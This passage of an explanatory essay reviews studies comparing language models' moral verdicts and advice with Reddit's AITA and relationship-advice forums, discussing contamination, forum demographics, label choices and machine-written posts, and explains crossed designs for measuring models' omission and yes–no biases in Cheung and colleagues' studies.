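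Russo and colleagues also compared the values mentioned in the explanations. They used a language model to extract value expressions, such as the emotional well-being of a brother, and grouped 3,783 of these under 60 headings. Nine of the ten most common values were the same for people and models, but the top ten made up 81.6% of the models' mentions and only 35.2% of people's. Autonomy alone made up 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's. The values that people mentioned more often than models did included inclusivity, convenience and communication.

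Some of this difference is unsurprising, because the human explanations came from thousands of people with their own experiences and habits of speech, while the others came from ten models answering the same short prompt repeatedly. But people who ask chatbots for advice also consult a small number of models, so the narrow range of the models' explanations could still matter in practice.

The researchers tried to widen the range of values models use with a method they call Dynamic Moral Profiling. Before each request, the method draws a set of values at random, favouring those that commenters often mention on the same topic. The prompt then tells the model how much weight to give each value. In a quarrel over money, one request might stress family and another property, which could lead the model to answer differently.

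According to the 2025 version, this method cut the average gap from the panel's 22 percentage points to 8. The top ten values' share of mentions fell from 81.6% to 51.3%. Profiles based on six broad moral categories from psychology brought no improvement, which suggests that the more specific values mattered.

On the most divided dilemmas, the reported gap fell from 31 points to 5. That is surprisingly small, because the shares in two random groups of 32 people from the same evenly split crowd would differ by about 10 points on average by chance. The profiles also came from the explanations of the commenters whose judgements served as the standard, so the method might do less well on dilemmas from elsewhere. Models can produce a wider range of judgements when a prompt tells them what to value, but ordinary users don't write such prompts and usually read only one reply.

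### Newer models

In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen later gave 2,939 posts from early 2025 to four newer models: GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B. Pairs of models gave the same verdict on 63.4% to 77.3% of posts, averaging 70.8%. After a correction for chance, agreement ranged from 0.32 to 0.62. The earlier study used a slightly different correction, but its closest pair reached only 0.33, so the newer models seem more alike. They were also fairly consistent when asked repeatedly. GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict all three times on 96.1% of posts, and DeepSeek V3 on 86.6%.

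The models still disagree with one another about disputed posts. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, by the same researchers, used the 1,000 posts on which commenters disagreed most. When each model judged the posts on its own, GPT-4.1 chose NTA about 76% of the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet about 52% and Gemini 2.0 Flash about 27%. Gemini blamed only the narrator in 39% of its verdicts, and GPT-4.1 did so in about 6%. Someone whose behaviour divides the forum could therefore get a very different answer from another chatbot.

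The closest replication of Russo and colleagues' result is *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026), which uses scenarios based on personality questionnaires instead of Reddit posts. It tested 25 models, including Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, on 2,262 scenarios in which a user asks for advice on choosing between two courses of action. For each scenario, ten people picked the action they thought better, and each model answered 20 times in its own words.

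The researchers used the same measure, the absolute difference between the human and model shares, and also found that the gap was largest where people were most divided. Even when people split evenly, a model's answers matched each other more than 91% of the time on average. The instruction to commit to one action may have encouraged this consistency, but the human participants also had to choose, and they still disagreed with one another.

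Answers from different models also agreed at least 83% of the time, much more often than on disputed AITA posts. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because AITA's five labels leave more room for disagreement than a choice between two actions, and the scenarios were about traits such as assertiveness and impulsiveness rather than blame.

Some models also went against a clear human consensus. In one scenario, a user has five minutes to book a cheap trip to Iceland and hasn't checked their savings or work schedule. All ten people advised waiting, but Grok 4 recommended booking. Even some of the strongest models went against the consensus in 15–20% of high-consensus cases.

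Free-form relationship advice showed the opposite pattern to Russo and colleagues' verdicts. *Recognition Without Authorization* (van Nuenen, 2026) compared four inexpensive models with the highest-voted suitable comments on 11,565 posts from another Reddit forum, r/relationship_advice. The models noticed many of the same problems as the commenters but were much less likely to tell the person to leave. In 153 posts, many about abuse or threats to safety, at least 70% of the comments favoured leaving. The models recommended leaving about half as often as people did on these posts. The gap was wider where commenters agreed more.

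The type of answer may explain the difference. A model that must choose between "acceptable" and "unacceptable" can condemn an abusive partner without telling anyone what to do. In open advice, it can recognise the abuse and still suggest reflection or a calm conversation. A model that usually agrees with commenters' verdicts in clear cases may therefore still give different advice from most of them. Van Nuenen measured advice by counting words and phrases, which is crude, but two people who compared 50 pairs of replies almost never disagreed about which leaned more towards leaving.

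### Agreement and correctness

Even a perfect match with the forum wouldn't make a model's verdicts correct, because the human verdicts only reflect what some Reddit users thought and which comments other users voted up. Sachdeva and van Nuenen warn that agreement with a young, disproportionately male and liberal group doesn't mean a model has been successfully given human values. Van Nuenen likewise uses r/relationship_advice as a point of comparison rather than a gold standard. Its users readily tell people to leave, which assumes that those people have the money and somewhere to go.

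Matching the crowd's proportions isn't an obvious goal either. If 40% of commenters excuse a cruel act, a model that excuses it in 40% of its replies would match them perfectly, but each user would get one of the two answers more or less at random. Taubenfeld and colleagues therefore treat the gap as a diagnostic and don't argue that a chatbot should draw its advice from the spread of public opinion. They also worry that a model that always takes the same side will push millions of users in one direction on questions that divide people. Russo and colleagues suggest studying replies that present several moral views at once, so that a single answer could reflect the disagreement.

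Models can also reach the same verdict as people for different reasons. Machidon (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, collected labels and reasons from people and models for 500 items based on ETHICS, an established set of moral test questions. The models often matched the majority's label, but even then they weighed considerations such as harm, respect, justice and keeping promises differently from people. A model that agrees with people on the test cases may therefore disagree with them on others.

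Comparing a model's verdicts with the forum's is most useful when nearly all commenters agree. If they clear a narrator whom the model blames, the model may have misread the story or the labels, as Mistral seems to have done, or its verdict may reflect something the commenters missed. Someone has to read the post and the model's explanation to find out which. When commenters are evenly split, a mismatch with the official verdict is very weak evidence that the model made a mistake.

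## What is gained and lost by taking test items from Reddit?

A model's score for agreeing with the forum depends on the posts as well as the model. AITA gives researchers a huge number of realistic cases that people have already judged, but most of the features that make it convenient can also distort the score.

### What the forum provides

The most obvious advantage of Reddit is the number of posts. Nguyen and colleagues downloaded 148,691 posts and 18.5 million comments, and kept 108,307 posts and almost 9 million comments after removing very short posts and those with fewer than ten comments. Reddit users also provide verdicts for free. Sachdeva and van Nuenen had about 44 per post, whereas Taubenfeld and colleagues had to find ten people to judge each of their scenarios. Russo and colleagues put the total cost of their experiment at $556.

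More verdicts give a better estimate of how much people disagree. Suppose 60% of a large population would clear a narrator. If ten people chosen at random judge the case, the share who clear the narrator will typically differ from 60% by about 15 percentage points. With 44 people, the typical error falls to about 7 points. This calculation assumes that the judges are a random sample and don't influence one another, and neither is true of the forum.

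Everyday conflicts are also more varied than the ones researchers tend to invent. The typology in *A large-scale investigation of everyday moral dilemmas* separates intentional harm from "allowed harm", where someone may be failing to prevent harm to another person. It also separates overreactions from underreactions. Ordinary quarrels therefore already contain the contrast between acts and omissions that psychologists wrote into their stories about tennis players and mechanics.

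The forum also keeps receiving new posts, over 800 a day in 2019 according to VICE's *On Reddit’s ‘Am I the Asshole?’*. Researchers can therefore keep replacing their test items, which they need to do because developers train language models on Reddit.

### Contamination and its remedies

A model trained on an AITA thread may have seen the post together with the comments and the official verdict. If a researcher later uses that post as a test item, the model may repeat the verdict without reasoning about the case, which makes its agreement score too high. This is called contamination. Even if the model never saw that post, it may have learned from thousands of similar threads how the forum usually rules on weddings or borrowed money. That is closer to real knowledge of people's opinions, but it may not help with a case described in a different style.

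One remedy is to use posts written after the model's training data ends. The text stays as the commenters read it, so the comparison remains fair. But this works only until newer models are trained on those posts. Sachdeva and van Nuenen's posts ended in March 2023, and the researchers left out newer, cheaper models because these had probably been trained on them. Some developers hadn't published a cut-off date. For *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, the same researchers collected new posts from early 2025, which developers may since have used to train newer models.

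Using Reddit posts as test items makes progress hard to track. If researchers give every generation of models the same posts, the training data of later models may include them. If researchers use new posts each time, a higher score could mean a better model or an easier batch. Testing the old models on the new posts too would help, as long as developers keep those models available.

The other main remedy is to rewrite the posts. Russo and colleagues used both remedies by having GPT-4o-mini retell posts from after the GPT models' cut-off. Retelling makes it harder for a model to match the text to a thread it has memorised, and it removes cues that would prompt the model to imitate the forum. But it also changes the test item. In the *Fragility* study, retelling posts from another point of view, without the forum's language, changed 24.3% of verdicts.

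Russo and colleagues' screening test doesn't directly measure contamination either. They asked GPT-4o-mini whether each retelling appeared to come from AITA, which tests whether it recognises the genre. A model could recognise the genre in a post written after its training, or reproduce a memorised verdict on an old story without identifying the source. And a text that GPT-4o-mini fails to recognise might still have been in the training data for Claude or Llama.

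### What survived the screening

Only 7.2% of the posts were included in the Moral Dilemma Dataset. The retellings no longer contained the forum's labels, so GPT-4o-mini probably identified many of them by the kind of story, such as a relative demanding money or a guest ruining a wedding. If so, the screening removed many of the typical family quarrels that had made the forum attractive.

The remaining posts may also include some that GPT-4o-mini retold especially loosely, since a vague story is harder to recognise than a detailed one. The published example about the restaurant cashier fits this explanation because it doesn't make clear whose conduct is in question, but a single example is weak evidence. Loose retellings would make the models look worse than they are. The commenters judged the full post, so a model could disagree with them simply because the retelling left out the detail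 that decided the case.

Another problem is that GPT-4o-mini rewrote and screened the posts and was then one of the models tested, which could make some models look better. The *Fragility* study used Gemini 2.5 Flash to alter posts and excluded it from judging them, because a model may respond to the style of its own writing. In Russo and colleagues' results, the three OpenAI models had the smallest gaps of any individual models. They may have been better at the task, but this design can't rule out an advantage from reading text written by a model from the same company.

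The average gap of 0.25 also depends on the mix of easy and hard cases. The five consensus groups in the dataset are almost exactly equal in size. Forum posts are unlikely to divide so evenly on their own, so the researchers probably balanced the sample or drew the boundaries to make the groups equal. A balanced sample is useful for studying disagreement, but models did worst on divided cases, so the average gap would be smaller on a collection with a larger share of clear-cut posts.

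Recent posts in their original wording are the better choice for studying agreement with the forum. Rewritten versions of the same posts are more useful as a second condition, because the difference in scores shows how much the wording matters. Anyone who screens the rewritten posts should also report how the discarded ones differ from those they keep.

### Who is judging

The most detailed data on the forum's users come from a VICE survey in August 2019, which over 15,000 people completed. Over 68% lived in North America and 22% in Europe, and more than 80% were white. About 77% were aged 18 to 34, and only 3.4% were 45 or over. Just under 70% had never married, though many of the forum's posts are about marriage. About three quarters placed themselves on the left, and about two thirds were atheists or agnostics. These figures are rough, because the respondents chose to take part and made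 up only about 1.5% of the forum's users, and they are now seven years old.

Most AITA users appear to be women, although Sachdeva and van Nuenen describe Reddit's users as disproportionately male and assume that AITA is similar. In VICE's survey of the forum, 63% of respondents were women, though women may have been more willing to complete it. Hou, Daumé and Rudinger (2026), in *Intergroup Bias Predicts Expressions of Social Judgment and Empathy*, identified 105,376 people who had given their age and gender in their posts, and 69% of them were women. Women also wrote 81% of the 126,716 comments in the main analysis. People who state their gender may differ from those who don't, but two different methods both found a majority of women.

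The commenters' gender balance has a small effect on verdicts. Hou and colleagues found that commenters were 3.18 percentage points more likely to clear a narrator of their own gender, after allowing for the topic, the length of the post and other differences. The effect grew to 5.4 points when the other person in the quarrel was of the opposite gender. Commenters were also slightly kinder to narrators close to their own age. If women write about four fifths of the comments, the 3.18-point preference alone would give female narrators an advantage of about two points. *Analysis of Moral Judgement on Reddit* (2021) found that people who described themselves as men were more often judged to be at fault, but this may be partly because men and women post about different behaviour.

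Researchers could correct for this by giving more weight to comments from underrepresented groups, but they know very little about most commenters. Hou and colleagues could establish the age and gender of both commenter and narrator for 194,576 of almost 37 million comments, about 0.5 per cent. Voters are even harder to study because their votes are anonymous. Just over half of VICE's respondents had never posted or commented, though they could still vote.

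Nationality is likely to matter more than gender, because customs about family duties, money and hospitality vary widely between countries. A model's answer that adult children should support their parents might differ from AITA's verdict but be acceptable to most people in another country. A test scored against AITA's verdicts would count that answer as an error. Weighting can't correct for a group that is almost absent, so researchers would need judgements from people in other countries. Awad and colleagues could compare 42 countries because they put the same short dilemmas to everyone. Long posts full of American slang and assumptions are much harder to translate.

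### One side of the story

Commenters and models both rely on the narrator's account. Peter Ditto, a psychologist VICE interviewed about the forum, says people tend to blame circumstances for their own behaviour but character for other people's. When a narrator explains the circumstances, readers tend to see the behaviour as the narrator does. VICE gives the example of a post titled "AITA for spraying the neighbourhood kids with my garden hose?", whose author the forum cleared.

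Models and commenters read the same one-sided account, so its one-sidedness doesn't necessarily distort a comparison between them. But even perfect agreement may mean only that the model is as easily persuaded by the poster as the commenters are.

Sachdeva and van Nuenen suggest retelling each post from the other person's point of view and asking the model again. If the model clears the narrator both times, it is responding to who tells the story more than to the events. According to the *Fragility* study, Cheng and colleagues found that models affirmed conflicting perspectives in nearly half of AITA cases when shown opposing accounts. The drawback is that someone has to invent the other person's version. The cousin on moving day would surely mention things that the narrator left out, and whoever writes the second account would have to guess what they were.

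The narrator's advantage is one likely reason why "not the asshole" (NTA) is the most common verdict. Another is that people who feel wronged are more likely to post than people who have obviously behaved badly. The share of NTA verdicts, which is also the score of a program that always answers NTA, varies between collections. A model with 70% raw agreement would score well above that program on Nguyen and colleagues' collection of posts from 2019, where 55% of verdicts were NTA, but below it on Sachdeva and van Nuenen's, where 76% were.

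Researchers can also change the skew unintentionally when they filter posts for quality. *Analysis of Moral Judgement on Reddit* found that NTA posts typically get higher scores, so a minimum score favours them. Nguyen and colleagues found that YTA ("you're the asshole") posts attract more comments, an average of 108 compared with 79 for NTA posts, so a minimum number of comments favours YTA posts. Sachdeva and van Nuenen's filters, which included a minimum score of 25, reduced 13,205 posts to 10,826. The score requirement excluded only about the lowest-scoring 8%, so it can't explain much of their large NTA majority.

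One way to deal with the skew is to calculate accuracy separately for each of the five labels and average the results. The program that always answers NTA gets 100% on NTA and 0% on the other four labels, so its score drops from 76% to 20%. But in Sachdeva and van Nuenen's data, the three rarest labels cover less than 7% of the posts and would determine three fifths of this score, so a few hundred unusual posts could decide which model came first. It is safer to report the result for each label alongside any average.

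### From comments to a verdict

The official verdict depends on votes as well as opinions, and early comments have more time to collect votes. From November 2022 to early April 2023, the eventual top comment appeared an average of 14.5 minutes after the post. Some of these comments may have won because they put the obvious answer well, but others probably benefited from being early. *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (2016) points out that readers often take a comment's visible score as a sign of what most people think, and may feel uncomfortable disagreeing.

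Counting all the comments makes a single popular one less important, but commenters still read each other. Goglia, Vega and Gandelli (2025), in *Influence of the majority group on individual judgments in online spontaneous conversations*, studied comments in 4,695 threads after the official verdict appeared at 18 hours. Only 1% of users came back with a new judgement, so almost all the later judgements came from newcomers. A smaller share of the later comments contained a judgement. Newcomers who judged tended to agree with the official verdict on whether the narrator was to blame, but moved away from its exact label.

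Researchers can avoid this influence by using only comments from the first 18 hours, but they lose later opinions and still can't remove the effect of earlier comments and votes. They also have to decide how to treat commenters who don't give a label. Goglia and colleagues found no judgement in about half of all comments. If some of those commenters stayed neutral because they were unsure, counting only the labels makes commenters as a group look more certain than they were.

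### What two labels leave out

Many researchers reduce the five labels to two by merging some labels or dropping them. Hou and colleagues merged NAH ("no assholes here") with NTA, and ESH ("everyone sucks here") with YTA, as did Nguyen and colleagues for some of their comparisons. Russo and colleagues kept only NTA and YTA. In *Analysis of Moral Judgement on Reddit*, NAH and ESH made up 13.6% of about 1.26 million comments with one of these four labels. The 1.4% that Russo and colleagues report for all the labels they dropped therefore looks too low. Their shares for NTA and YTA, 63% and 27%, also add up to only 90%.

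Merging labels can hide disagreement. If the verdicts on the narrator who wouldn't buy her sister emergency contraception are merged, four models clear the narrator and three blame her. GPT-4, which blamed nobody, then appears to agree with Claude Haiku, which blamed the sister.

Dropping NAH and ESH instead will make models look more consistent than they are, because these are the cases where their verdicts are least stable. In the *Fragility* study, small changes to the text altered 54.0% of the verdicts that blamed nobody and 50.6% of those that blamed everyone, compared with 8.9% of those that blamed only the other person.

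People do apply two labels more reliably than five. In the same study, two people sorted 100 free-text replies from models. They agreed on 66.1% of them when using five categories and on 88.7% when deciding only whether the reply blamed the narrator. The best compromise is to collect all five labels and merge them later, so that readers can see both results.

### Invented and machine-written posts

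Nobody checks whether an AITA story is true. Commenters can judge an invented quarrel as well as a real one, and a model can judge the same text, so invented posts mainly weaken the claim that the collection represents problems people actually have. An author who wants attention may also add a shocking title or a convenient twist, which would make the post poor evidence about ordinary life.

Text written by language models is a more serious problem. Datomancer (2025), a personal blog, lists possible reasons for posting it, such as building up an account to sell or collecting drama to reuse in TikTok videos. Estimates of how common it is vary widely. *Machines in the Crowd* (La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli, 2025) searched for machine-written text posted from 2022 to 2024 in 51 Reddit forums, including r/AITAH, a forum similar to AITA. It found little overall, with peaks of up to 9% in some forums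 in some months. But it counted only long texts that its detector rated at least 99% likely to be machine-written. Lowering that threshold to 95% doubled the estimate.

Moderators suspect a much higher share, estimating that AI tools may have written or "enhanced" nearly half of all submissions, according to the blog of the marketing company Stan Ventures. This is a guess, and it includes posts that a person wrote and then corrected with Grammarly, so it isn't comparable with La Cava and colleagues' figure. Boran (2026), in *Forget AI slop. We’re entering our generative smog era*, describes a Cornell study in which 15 moderators of over a hundred forums complained of declining quality and disrupted social life on the forums.

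Machine-written comments damage a test more than machine-written posts do, because the comments supply the human standard. A model could then score well by agreeing with another model. Choosing popular comments doesn't necessarily avoid this. Van Nuenen used highly voted comments from r/relationship_advice as the human side of a comparison. On that forum, La Cava and colleagues found ten months between December 2022 and November 2024 in which comments that their detector flagged as machine-written got significantly higher scores than the others. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that University of Zurich researchers used multiple accounts to post AI-generated comments on r/ChangeMyView, without permission, to study whether they could change people's views.

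Deleting every post that a detector flags may also remove a larger share of some people's writing than of others'. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) ran an older OpenAI detector on 59,947 Reddit posts. It flagged 1.9% of posts by people who were probably autistic and 1.5% of posts by Reddit users in general. The difference is small, and some of the flagged posts may have been machine-written.

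Researchers can reduce the risk of contamination by using posts from after a recent model's training cut-off, but those posts are more likely to be machine-written. Posts from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 are much more likely to be human-written, but they have been available as training data for years. Even Sachdeva and van Nuenen's older set, from October 2022 to March 2023, overlaps with the surge in machine-written text that La Cava and colleagues found in the months after the release. Researchers can at least compare results for older and newer posts. If a model agrees with the forum equally often on both, neither contamination nor machine-written text is likely to explain the whole score, although their effects could partly cancel out.

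### Consent and access

The narrators posted in public to ask strangers for a verdict, but they hadn't volunteered for a study. The relatives and friends in their stories had no say in the posts or the study. Hiding usernames gives limited protection, because anyone can search for a distinctive sentence and find the original post. Russo and colleagues therefore released only their retellings. This protects the narrators better, but it prevents other researchers from checking what GPT-4o-mini changed.

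Studies of commenters can reveal more about a person than any single post does. Hou and colleagues took people's ages and genders from their earlier posts, and Russo and colleagues estimated commenters' age, gender and politics from the other forums they used. Such profiles help researchers learn whose opinions they are measuring, but few users would expect anyone to compile them.

Deleted posts create a conflict between privacy and accuracy. Sachdeva and van Nuenen excluded them from their dataset, which respects the narrators' apparent wishes. But if people delete their posts more often after other users have blamed them, the remaining posts will contain too many NTA verdicts.

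Access has also become less certain. Sachdeva and van Nuenen collected their data just before Reddit restricted its API, the interface through which programs download posts, in April 2023. Others have used the API since, but Reddit can change its terms. Publishing a dataset makes research easier to check and saves other researchers from downloading the posts themselves. It also makes the test items easier for developers to include in training data, deliberately or by accident.

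### Compared with written and generated dilemmas

Dilemmas that researchers write themselves avoid most of these problems. They involve no real person's private life, and the researchers can decide exactly what the reader knows. They can also ask a chosen group of people to judge each case without seeing one another's answers. But they must recruit those people, which usually means fewer cases and fewer judgements. The dilemmas also reflect the researchers' own ideas about which details matter. And they don't stay safe from contamination for long, since a model may have read as much about the trolley problem as about any Reddit thread.

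Language models can produce any number of new dilemmas cheaply, but researchers still have to find people to judge them. The model also chooses the details, so the stories may reflect how it tends to describe things. Models seem more dependable when they edit existing posts. Two reviewers checked 100 of the altered posts in the *Fragility* study and found that all of them kept the central conflict and 94% passed every check. The failures were mostly small, such as an awkwardly placed sentence.

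Real Reddit posts are hard to replace for testing whether a model can handle a long, partial and untidy account. They are much less suitable for measuring omission bias or yes–no bias, because each narrator describes one situation with one default and asks one question. Researchers have to write the opposite version themselves for comparison.

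## What did the first controlled experiments on omission and yes–no bias find?

Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder wrote opposite versions of this kind for a June 2025 article in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. In three studies, they compared chatbots with people and found that the chatbots preferred inaction more strongly, and that most also leaned towards answering "no". In a fourth study, they compared versions of a single model to find out where these biases came from.

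### One answer, three explanations

Suppose a model is asked only the first question from 404 Media's roommate example, whether to leave an important call to help the roommate, and answers "no". It may have judged that the call matters more than the roommate's problem. It may prefer inaction, which here means staying on the call. Or it may tend to answer "no" whatever the question means. Asking the same question a thousand times would show how reliably the model answers "no", but not which explanation is correct.

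The second question, "Do you stay in the meeting?", can reveal a bias towards answering "no". But if a model switches to "yes", the reason may be that the call is important or that staying requires no action.

To tell whether a model puts the meeting first or just prefers inaction, the researcher has to change the default. Suppose the meeting hasn't started yet and you are sitting with your roommate, who is asking for help. Doing nothing now means staying to help, and you would have to get up to join the meeting. A model that puts the meeting first would go, while a model that prefers inaction would stay.

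Pairing each default with each wording gives four versions. Researchers call this a crossed design. The table shows invented results for a model that answers each version 100 times.

| Situation | Question | Meaning of "yes" | Answers "yes" | Chooses to help | Chooses inaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the call | Do you leave the meeting? | Help, by acting | 25% | 25% | 75% |
| On the call | Do you stay in the meeting? | Don't help, by doing nothing | 45% | 55% | 45% |
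| With the roommate | Do you go to the meeting? | Don't help, by acting | 5% | 95% | 95% |
| With the roommate | Do you stay with your roommate? | Help, by doing nothing | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| **Average** | | | **35%** | **60%** | **70%** |

The model's stance is the average share of its answers that favour helping, which is 60%. Helping requires action in two versions and inaction in the other two, so a preference for inaction lowers the share in the first pair, raises it in the second, and cancels out of the average. A bias towards "no" also cancels out, because helping means answering "yes" in two versions and "no" in the other two.

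The biases themselves are differences between pairs of versions:

> omission bias = helping when it requires no action − helping when it requires action
> = (95 + 65)/2 − (25 + 55)/2 = 80 − 40 = 40 points
>
> yes–no bias = helping when it takes a "no" − helping when it takes a "yes"
> = (55 + 95)/2 − (25 + 65)/2 = 75 − 45 = 30 points

This model mildly favours helping. A researcher who asked only "Do you leave the meeting?" would get 75% "no" and conclude that the model puts work first, while one who asked only "Do you go to the meeting?" would get 95% "no" and conclude that it puts helping first. The model also meets the strict definition of omission bias because, averaged over the two wordings, it chooses inaction 60% of the time on the call and 80% of the time with the roommate, although inaction leads to opposite outcomes in the two cases.

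The same yes–no bias can look half as large under a different measure. The invented model answers "no" 65% of the time, which is 15 points above an even split, but how often it chooses the same option differs by 30 points between the two wordings. Figures from different articles are directly comparable only if they use the same measure.

Dropping half of the versions brings back some of the ambiguity. With only "Do you leave the meeting?" and "Do you go to the meeting?", a "no" means inaction both times. The model would answer "no" 85% of the time, and nobody could tell how much of this came from each bias. A later, larger test in *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of this kind.

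The calculation also assumes that reversing the default changes nothing else that matters, which is hard to achieve. Leaving a call interrupts your colleagues, for example, while failing to join one may not, so a model's answers to the two situations could reasonably differ. Using many different stories makes it less likely that a flaw like this in one story produces the overall result.

### Study 1: a preference for inaction

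Cheung and colleagues began with 22 dilemmas and 285 participants from a representative US sample. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and the chatbot version of Meta's Llama 3.1, according to Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*. All four models are now several generations old.

Thirteen of the items were moral dilemmas that set the benefits of a choice against a moral rule. They included whether to allow medically assisted suicide and whether to blow the whistle on unethical practices. The other nine were collective action problems, in which a person's own interest conflicts with the good of a group. One example is whether to save water during a drought.

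The researchers asked the models either to answer as a participant would or to advise someone on the decision. Dolan reports that the biases appeared across prompting methods, so an adviser's caution about telling a stranger to do something drastic is unlikely to be the whole explanation for the models' preference for inaction.

The requests to answer as a participant also matter in practice, because some researchers have proposed using models instead of people in psychology experiments. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) caution against this in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*. The differences that Cheung and colleagues found are one reason for their caution.

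In the moral dilemmas, the models usually endorsed inaction, and did so more often than people did. Dolan adds that this happened whether or not the action broke a moral rule. The footbridge case can't separate respect for rules from a preference for inaction, but if a model still prefers inaction when acting would break no rule, respect for rules can't fully explain its answers.

However, Study 1 could not rule out a bias towards answering "no". *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording* (Huang, 2026), which reused Study 1's data and most of its dilemmas, describes that study's questions as having an "action framing". If all the questions asked whether to act, "no" always meant inaction, as in the incomplete version of the roommate test.

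### Why altruism complicates the picture

In the collective action problems, the models chose the altruistic option more often than people did. Dolan reports that the researchers warned this may come from fine-tuning the models to be helpful and avoid harm, and may not reflect deep moral reasoning. Altruistic advice also isn't always good advice, since a person who asks whether to donate money may need it themselves.

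404 Media reports figures for choices about helping others but doesn't identify the study they come from. People chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The four models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time on average when it required doing nothing.

404 Media concludes that the models act much like people when altruism requires action. The two 50% figures probably have different causes, though. Suppose a model leans towards altruism by 25 points and towards inaction by another 25. When altruism requires action, the two leanings cancel:

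> 50 + 25 − 25 = 50%

When altruism requires doing nothing, they add up:

> 50 + 25 + 25 = 100%

These results are very close to the reported ones. People's answers, by contrast, could be explained without either bias. The sum is only a rough guide, because no share can exceed 100% and an average over four models can hide large differences between them. But it shows why a model that matches people on one version of a dilemma may differ greatly from them on another.

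404 Media illustrates the figures with someone who hates a job that helps many people, and asks "Do you quit?" and "Do you stay?" Staying is the altruistic choice under either wording, and it requires no action because the person already has the job. For altruism to require action, the example would have to start with someone deciding whether to take the job.

### Study 2: the pull towards "no"

In Study 2, Cheung and colleagues reworded the dilemmas to test whether logically equivalent versions led to the same decision. They recruited 474 new participants and preregistered the study, meaning they recorded their plan in advance.

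The models again preferred inaction more than people did. Most of them also leaned towards answering "no", strongly enough that a change in wording flipped their decision or advice. An earlier version from 2024, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, identified GPT-4o as the exception. The published abstract says only that "most" models had the bias.

Both biases can affect a chatbot's answer when a user asks whether to do something. Someone is more likely to ask "Should I report my colleague?" than "Should I keep quiet about my colleague?" Omission bias favours keeping quiet under either wording, but a bias towards "no" favours keeping quiet only under the first. The invented model in the roommate example chooses inaction 85% of the time when the question is about acting, but only 55% when it is about not acting. The more common wording would therefore make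 the model look more passive than it is on average across the two.

Huang calculates from Cheung and colleagues' published data that changing the framing shifted people's choices by about 12 percentage points on average, but not towards "no". When Cheung and colleagues say that people lacked the yes–no bias, they mean only that people had no general leaning towards "no".

The size of the effects is harder to compare between people and models. Each person judged each dilemma once, as Huang points out, so an even split could come from undecided people or from two groups with firm opposing views. The researchers asked the models the same questions hundreds of times. In Huang's tests of newer models, repeated answers to one wording were nearly unanimous, which makes a model more like a single respondent than a group of people.

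If rewording a question shifts everyone in a crowd slightly towards "no", only the people who were nearly undecided will change their answers. If a model gives nearly the same answer every time, the same rewording may change almost all its answers on a dilemma where it is nearly undecided, and none on a dilemma where it has a firm stance. The average bias therefore depends on how many of the chosen dilemmas leave the model nearly undecided.

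Hundreds of answers to the same dilemma can measure a model's response to it very precisely, but they can't show whether the model would respond the same way to other dilemmas. The number of dilemmas therefore matters more than the number of repeated answers. Lee and colleagues criticise the evidence for using only 13 paired vignettes and a few model families. They also object that the vignettes focus on a single type of conflict, between cost–benefit reasoning and moral rules.

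### Study 3: everyday dilemmas from Reddit

Cheung and colleagues then tested whether the biases would appear in everyday conflicts. They adapted posts from AITA and preregistered a study with 491 participants. The stories fell into AITA categories such as "pregnant", "family dog" and "roommate". In one kind of case, someone had to choose whether to spend time with a partner or with friends.

Contamination is less of a problem here than in tests of agreement with the forum. If a model had memorised a thread in which users sided with the roommate, it would lean towards helping in all four versions, which would affect its overall stance but not the differences between versions. Memorisation could still hide a bias, because the wording has little effect when the model already gives one outcome a very high probability.

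The models showed both biases again. According to 404 Media, the average difference between "yes" and "no" was 4.6 percentage points in people and ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points across the four models. If these figures are gaps between the two wordings, the most biased model was slightly more biased than the invented model, whose gap was 30 points. With a gap of 33.7 points, a model that otherwise favoured neither option would choose the same option about 67% of the time when that meant answering "no" and 33% of the time when it meant answering "yes".

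The least biased model was much closer to people than to the most biased model. The human figure of 4.6 points could be partly due to chance. If 491 people were divided evenly between two wordings of one dilemma, differences of four or five points would be common even if the wording had no effect. Averaging over several dilemmas would make the estimate more precise, but 404 Media gives no margin of error for people or models.

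Dolan reports that the human participants showed neither omission bias nor yes–no bias on these everyday stories. In the first two studies, the models exaggerated a preference for inaction that people also had. In the third, they showed one that people apparently didn't have, so "amplified" describes the models' omission bias less well here. Perhaps people are more reluctant to act when acting could cause serious harm, as in a decision about assisted suicide, than when it means disappointing a friend, but the study didn't test this explanation.

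404 Media describes the paired questions in two ways. Later in the article, it reports that the researchers compared "AITA for doing X?" with "AITA if I don't do X?" Those questions aren't opposites, unlike "Do you leave?" and "Do you stay?" A person might be blameless whether they leave the call or stay on it, so "no" to both could be a sensible judgement.

Cheung and colleagues describe their results as flips in decisions and advice, which suggests that they asked models what to do. Asking about blame would be a poor test of yes–no bias, because a lenient model could answer "no" for both options. Asking whether each option is acceptable has a similar problem, since both may be acceptable.

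### Study 4: three versions of Llama

All four models in the first three studies were chatbots that had gone through initial training on text and later fine-tuning, so the biases could have come from either stage. The initial training was an obvious possible source because people have omission bias and write most of the text that models learn from.

In Study 4, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1: one trained to predict text but not fine-tuned, the ordinary chatbot, and Centaur, which was fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. Dolan reports that the chatbot showed strong omission and yes–no biases, while the other two did not.

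This is good evidence that models don't simply pick up these biases from human writing. If the initial training were enough to produce them, the version without fine-tuning should have had them too. It's also unlikely that just any fine-tuning produces them, because Centaur was fine-tuned on different material and didn't develop strong biases. The biases therefore seem to come from something about turning Llama 3.1 into a chatbot.

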